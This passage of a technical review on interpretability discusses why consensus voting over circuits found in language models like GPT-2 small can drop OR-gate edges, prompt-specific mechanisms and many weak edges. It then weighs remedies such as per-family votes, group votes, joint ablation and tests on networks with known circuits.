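Chen and colleagues also roughly estimate how much OR gates contribute to instability. They extracted 30 circuits from GPT-2 small with different random seeds and, for each pair, counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit. They then repeated this with a procedure designed to find all the edges of an OR gate. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the procedure reduced the average difference between circuits by 90 edges for edge pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

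Two circuits of this size can differ by up to 2,000 edges, so the reductions are 4.5%, 1.1% and 0.2% of the maximum. The ordering fits the toy model, since EAP should miss OR edges consistently instead of alternating between them. But the effect is small, so OR gates probably cannot explain very low overlap between circuits.

### Patching in opposite directions

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways a component can combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER sums them. They find OR edges by combining the two directions of activation patching, corrupting an edge in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run.

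With two inputs that each contribute 1, changing one edge has these effects on the output:

| Gate | Output with both, one and no clean inputs | Corrupt one edge in a clean run | Restore one edge in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 0, 0 | falls by 1 | no change |
| OR | 1, 1, 0 | no change | rises by 1 |
| ADDER | 2, 1, 0 | falls by 1 | rises by 1 |

Corrupting edges therefore reveals complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and restoring them does the reverse. If an analyst scores each edge separately, corrupting edges in half of the configurations and restoring them in the other half, AND and OR edges will score 0.5 and only ADDER edges will score 1. The strict core will omit every AND and OR gate, however many prompts the analyst uses.

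Chen and colleagues use this disagreement to classify edges. They label an edge AND if only the corrupting direction finds it, OR if only the restoring direction does, and ADDER if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which is about changes to language models after pre-training, uses the same three gates.

To check the gate labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one edge did very little damage.

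The labels also match earlier findings about the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, needs input from both a head that detects a repeated token and one that tracks the previous token. OR gates mostly receive edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one later head.

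With ACDC, the combined circuits had nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. Keeping only the edges found in both directions would therefore discard about two-thirds of them. This would lose a smaller share of the behaviour, since ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, but it would still drop the two inputs that the induction head needs.

The two directions address different causal questions, so an analyst should not pool them. Running a separate vote for each direction takes roughly twice the compute. The analyst also has to keep about the same number of edges in both directions. If one circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the other leaves out, and the analyst will mislabel them as AND or OR.

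A faithfulness test cannot detect a missing OR edge. The smallest faithful circuit contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate, because a second would make the circuit larger without improving its behaviour. On average, Chen and colleagues' combined circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones. They did better on a different test, where removing them from the full model did more damage than removing ordinary circuits.

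### Mechanisms that serve only some prompts

When a vote pools different kinds of prompts, an edge that the model uses on only one kind can score no higher than that kind's share of the dataset. If that kind makes up 20% of the dataset and the model uses the edge on every prompt of that kind, the edge scores 0.2. Adding more prompts in the same proportions will not change this score.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found this kind of variation in the IOI task. Their method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. It identifies the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. Each signal comes from an earlier component, which writes it in a particular direction.

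One comparison used prompts that name two people in either order, with 15 wordings for each order. The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clusters, one for each order, while those in Pythia-160M formed many smaller clusters based on wording. With equal numbers of prompts in each order, a signal that GPT-2 small uses for only one order can score at most 0.5. A signal that Pythia-160M uses for only one of 15 equally common wordings would score 0.07.

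Some components recur even when their inputs do not. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the right name to the output whether it is the first or second of the two names, but uses different information to locate it in each case. If the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. If it comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

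A vote on heads would keep head 9.9 and hide this difference, while a strict vote on signals would keep the head's common inputs and discard both ways of finding the name. (A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive. The clusters do not depend on them.)

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division among GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement. Circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups of sentence templates, overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Their more stable scoring method, CEAP, still cannot merge circuits that differ between templates.

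Training sparser models didn't solve this either. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the increase may only mean that unrelated computations share more neurons.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. This may be too pessimistic, since thousands of phrasings could still use only a few circuits. But Wu and colleagues also describe a practical failure in which patching a circuit from one prompt, intended to encourage plural verbs, made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt.

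#### Different edges or different mechanisms

Low overlap between circuits found on different templates doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows. A better test is whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt works on another.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested whether circuits transfer between variants of the same task, using 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits transferred, and in the remaining seven, neither did.

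| Transfer | Pairs | Median Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| One direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 70% of their edges when their overlap is 0.54, and about 62% when it is 0.45. A strict vote between two variants would therefore discard about 30% of each circuit even when the circuits are interchangeable, and about 38% when they are not. Because these figures are so close, the share of edges that fail the vote is weak evidence of whether a mechanism has been lost.

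One-way transfer can mean that one circuit includes the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit found mostly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the reverse was not true. If the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one, a strict vote keeps only the smaller circuit and discards whatever the model needs for the third number.

Pooling the scores before extracting one circuit causes the opposite problem. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. The circuit from the mixed dataset worked on both tasks, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. But the circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit from entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition.

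Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in both single-task circuits, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. Averaging the scores produced a faithful circuit that combined two mechanisms, but it did not show that there were two. A strict vote between the single-task circuits would have kept at most their common edges and discarded those specific to either task.

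Strict cut-offs also remove important units within one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating the neurons that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size, by about 51% of the model's original accuracy. Raising the cut-off to 85% reduced this gap to between 5% and 19%. Many of the neurons responsible for the damage therefore appeared in at least half of the circuits but in fewer than 85%. Some may serve only certain prompts, while others may score near the threshold for inclusion in a circuit.

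CIRCUS votes on one prompt at a time, so it can't lose a mechanism by averaging over prompts. But someone who combines cores from different prompts, or treats the core for one prompt as an explanation of the whole task, can still miss a mechanism.

### Many weak edges

The consensus rule discards some edges because their individual effects are small, even if those effects add up. Suppose ten edges each supply 6% of a behaviour and 400 others each supply 0.1%. A threshold that keeps only the ten strong edges retains 60% of the behaviour and loses the 40% that the other edges supply together, because each of those edges looks negligible when tested separately.

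How much the weak edges matter varies from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues measured this by ranking a prompt's edges from strongest to weakest and calculating

$$\mu=\sum_{\ell}\ell\,u_\ell,$$

where $u_\ell$ is the share of the total absolute score held by the edge at rank $\ell$. If three edges have shares of 70, 20 and 10%, $\mu$ is 1.4. If their shares are 40, 30 and 30%, it is 1.9. A higher value means that more of the total is spread over low-ranking edges.

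On prompts where the full model's preference was weak, $\mu$ tended to be higher, and a circuit with a fixed number of edges captured less of the total score. When the preference was stronger, the scores of the top edges grew more than those of the rest. A fixed-size core will therefore tend to omit more of the model's computation on prompts where its preference is weak. Pruning by cumulative influence can adapt, since it keeps more edges when influence is spread more widely.

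Wu and colleagues consider the poor faithfulness scores on such prompts mostly harmless, because the absolute difference between the circuit and the model tends to be smaller there than on other prompts. Someone who wants a diagram of the main computation can reasonably leave out the weak edges.

This defence doesn't apply if the analyst wants a circuit that closely imitates the model. In the shared task, filtering out uncertain edges often made the imitation worse.

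### Recovering what the vote leaves out

#### Voting within prompt families

An analyst who knows that the prompts fall into families can run a separate vote in each one. If family $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the prompts, the pooled score is

$$s(e)=\sum_g\pi_g\,s_g(e),$$

where $s_g(e)$ is the edge's score within the family. Reporting each $s_g(e)$ distinguishes an edge that is essential in one family from an edge that appears occasionally in all of them. Both can have a pooled score of 0.2.

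The families may not be obvious in advance, since the same IOI prompts fell into different families in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Rai and colleagues propose finding them from the edge scores. For each prompt, they take the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score. They compress these sets to 20 dimensions, group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, and extract a circuit for each group.

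On a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, this gave seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, the new circuits clearly specialised in different variants, while a random split produced some division between variants in two pairs.

Clustering can suggest families but not confirm them. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than a random split. Rai and colleagues also had to specify the number of variants within a task, because the algorithm's automatic choice produced too many groups.

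Smaller groups also make the scores noisier. Dividing 1,000 prompts into ten equal families makes the standard error of each edge's average score within a family about 3.2 times larger. Keeping every edge that passes in at least one family also gives false edges more chances to pass. A false edge with an independent 5% chance of passing in each of ten families has about a 40% chance of passing in at least one.

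Grouping prompts into families by the edges they use also risks circularity, because it will raise those edges' stability scores within each family even if the grouping is arbitrary. The analyst should define the families on one set of prompts and calculate the scores on another.

Franco and colleagues select a representative circuit for each cluster, the one with the smallest average distance to the others, instead of taking an intersection. In the example with *p* and *q*, the representative would be {*r*, *p*} or {*r*, *q*}, both of which work. But it would omit the other route and include any accidental edges from the prompt that produced it.

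#### Voting on groups of edges

Another option is to count interchangeable edges as one unit. The score of a group $H$ is then the fraction of views that contain at least one of its edges:

$$s(H)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\left[H\cap E^{(b)}\neq\varnothing\right].$$

In the opening example, {*p*, *q*} scores 1, so the core becomes "*r*, and either *p* or *q*". Cluster stability selection uses the same idea for correlated variables in a regression.

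Large groups score highly even if their edges are unrelated. Ten edges that each appear independently in 20% of views give their group a score of 0.89. The analyst therefore needs a reason to group the edges before the vote, such as that their heads have the same function and feed the same component. The analyst should also compare the group's score with those of random groups of the same size whose edges have similar individual scores.

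#### Ablating edges together

Neither kind of vote can show that two edges are interchangeable. For that, the analyst has to ablate them separately and then together. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the drop in the behaviour when the analyst ablates the set $S$ in the otherwise intact model. The interaction between two edges is

$$I(p,q)=\Delta(\{p,q\})-\Delta(\{p\})-\Delta(\{q\}).$$

For the gates in the earlier table, this value is 1 for OR, 0 for ADDER and −1 for AND. Values in between can describe edges that are only partly redundant, which the three labels cannot. The test can also find backup heads, because ablating a main head and its backup together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

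Testing every pair of contingent edges takes a lot of compute. The France prompt has 6,292 such edges under the current definition, which makes about 19.8 million pairs. Testing only pairs that enter the same component would reduce this to about 60,000 if each component received 20 of these edges, but it would miss alternative routes that meet only further downstream.

Ablating large blocks and halving any block that matters is faster, but it can miss these edges. If *p* and *q* are in the same block, ablating it breaks the behaviour. If the next split puts them in different halves, ablating either half alone has no effect, so the search finds neither.

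Keeping the contingent edges in the published result requires no computation, but it makes the circuit much harder to read. On the France prompt, the result would be about 11 times larger than the core. It would still leave out backups that no view contains and any group of three or more alternatives whose edges all score below 0.5. Joint ablation can reduce the list to the edges whose loss matters, with alternatives shown as a group.

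### Tests on networks with known circuits

Nobody has a complete list of the correct edges in an ordinary language model, so analysts cannot count how many a vote has wrongly removed. This count is possible in networks with known circuits, such as programs compiled with Tracr and the models in InterpBench, a set of small transformers trained to carry out tasks through specified circuits.

If $T$ is the set of true edges and $C_\tau$ is the core, the share of true edges lost is

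$$1-\frac{|C_\tau\cap T|}{|T|}.$$

The analyst would calculate this at each cut-off, along with the number of false edges that remain and the core's faithfulness. All three measures are necessary. In the example with *p* and *q*, the core {*r*, *q*} is missing a third of the true edges but still produces all of the behaviour, while {*r*} is missing two-thirds and produces none of it.

A program with only one route for each step has no alternative routes to divide the votes, so a consensus method could do well on it and still fail on a redundant network. A fair test would add duplicate routes, backups that become active only after an ablation, and steps that only some inputs need. The type of ablation also has to match the definition of the true circuit, as in Miller and colleagues' Tracr experiments.

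There seems to be no published test of this kind for a consensus method. Parekh tested CIRCUS on Gemma and Llama, where the true circuit is unknown. The shared task that Arad and colleagues describe included InterpBench, but its CMD results include no InterpBench score for the team that averaged several methods or the team that filtered edges by bootstrap.

Chen and colleagues' toy network would be a simple first test, because its correct edges are known and ACDC's result depends on the order in which it tests edges. Across many random orders, a strict vote should discard both OR edges, while a vote on the pair should keep them. A second test could intersect all 85 perfect XOR circuits from Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive search and check whether what remains still computes XOR.
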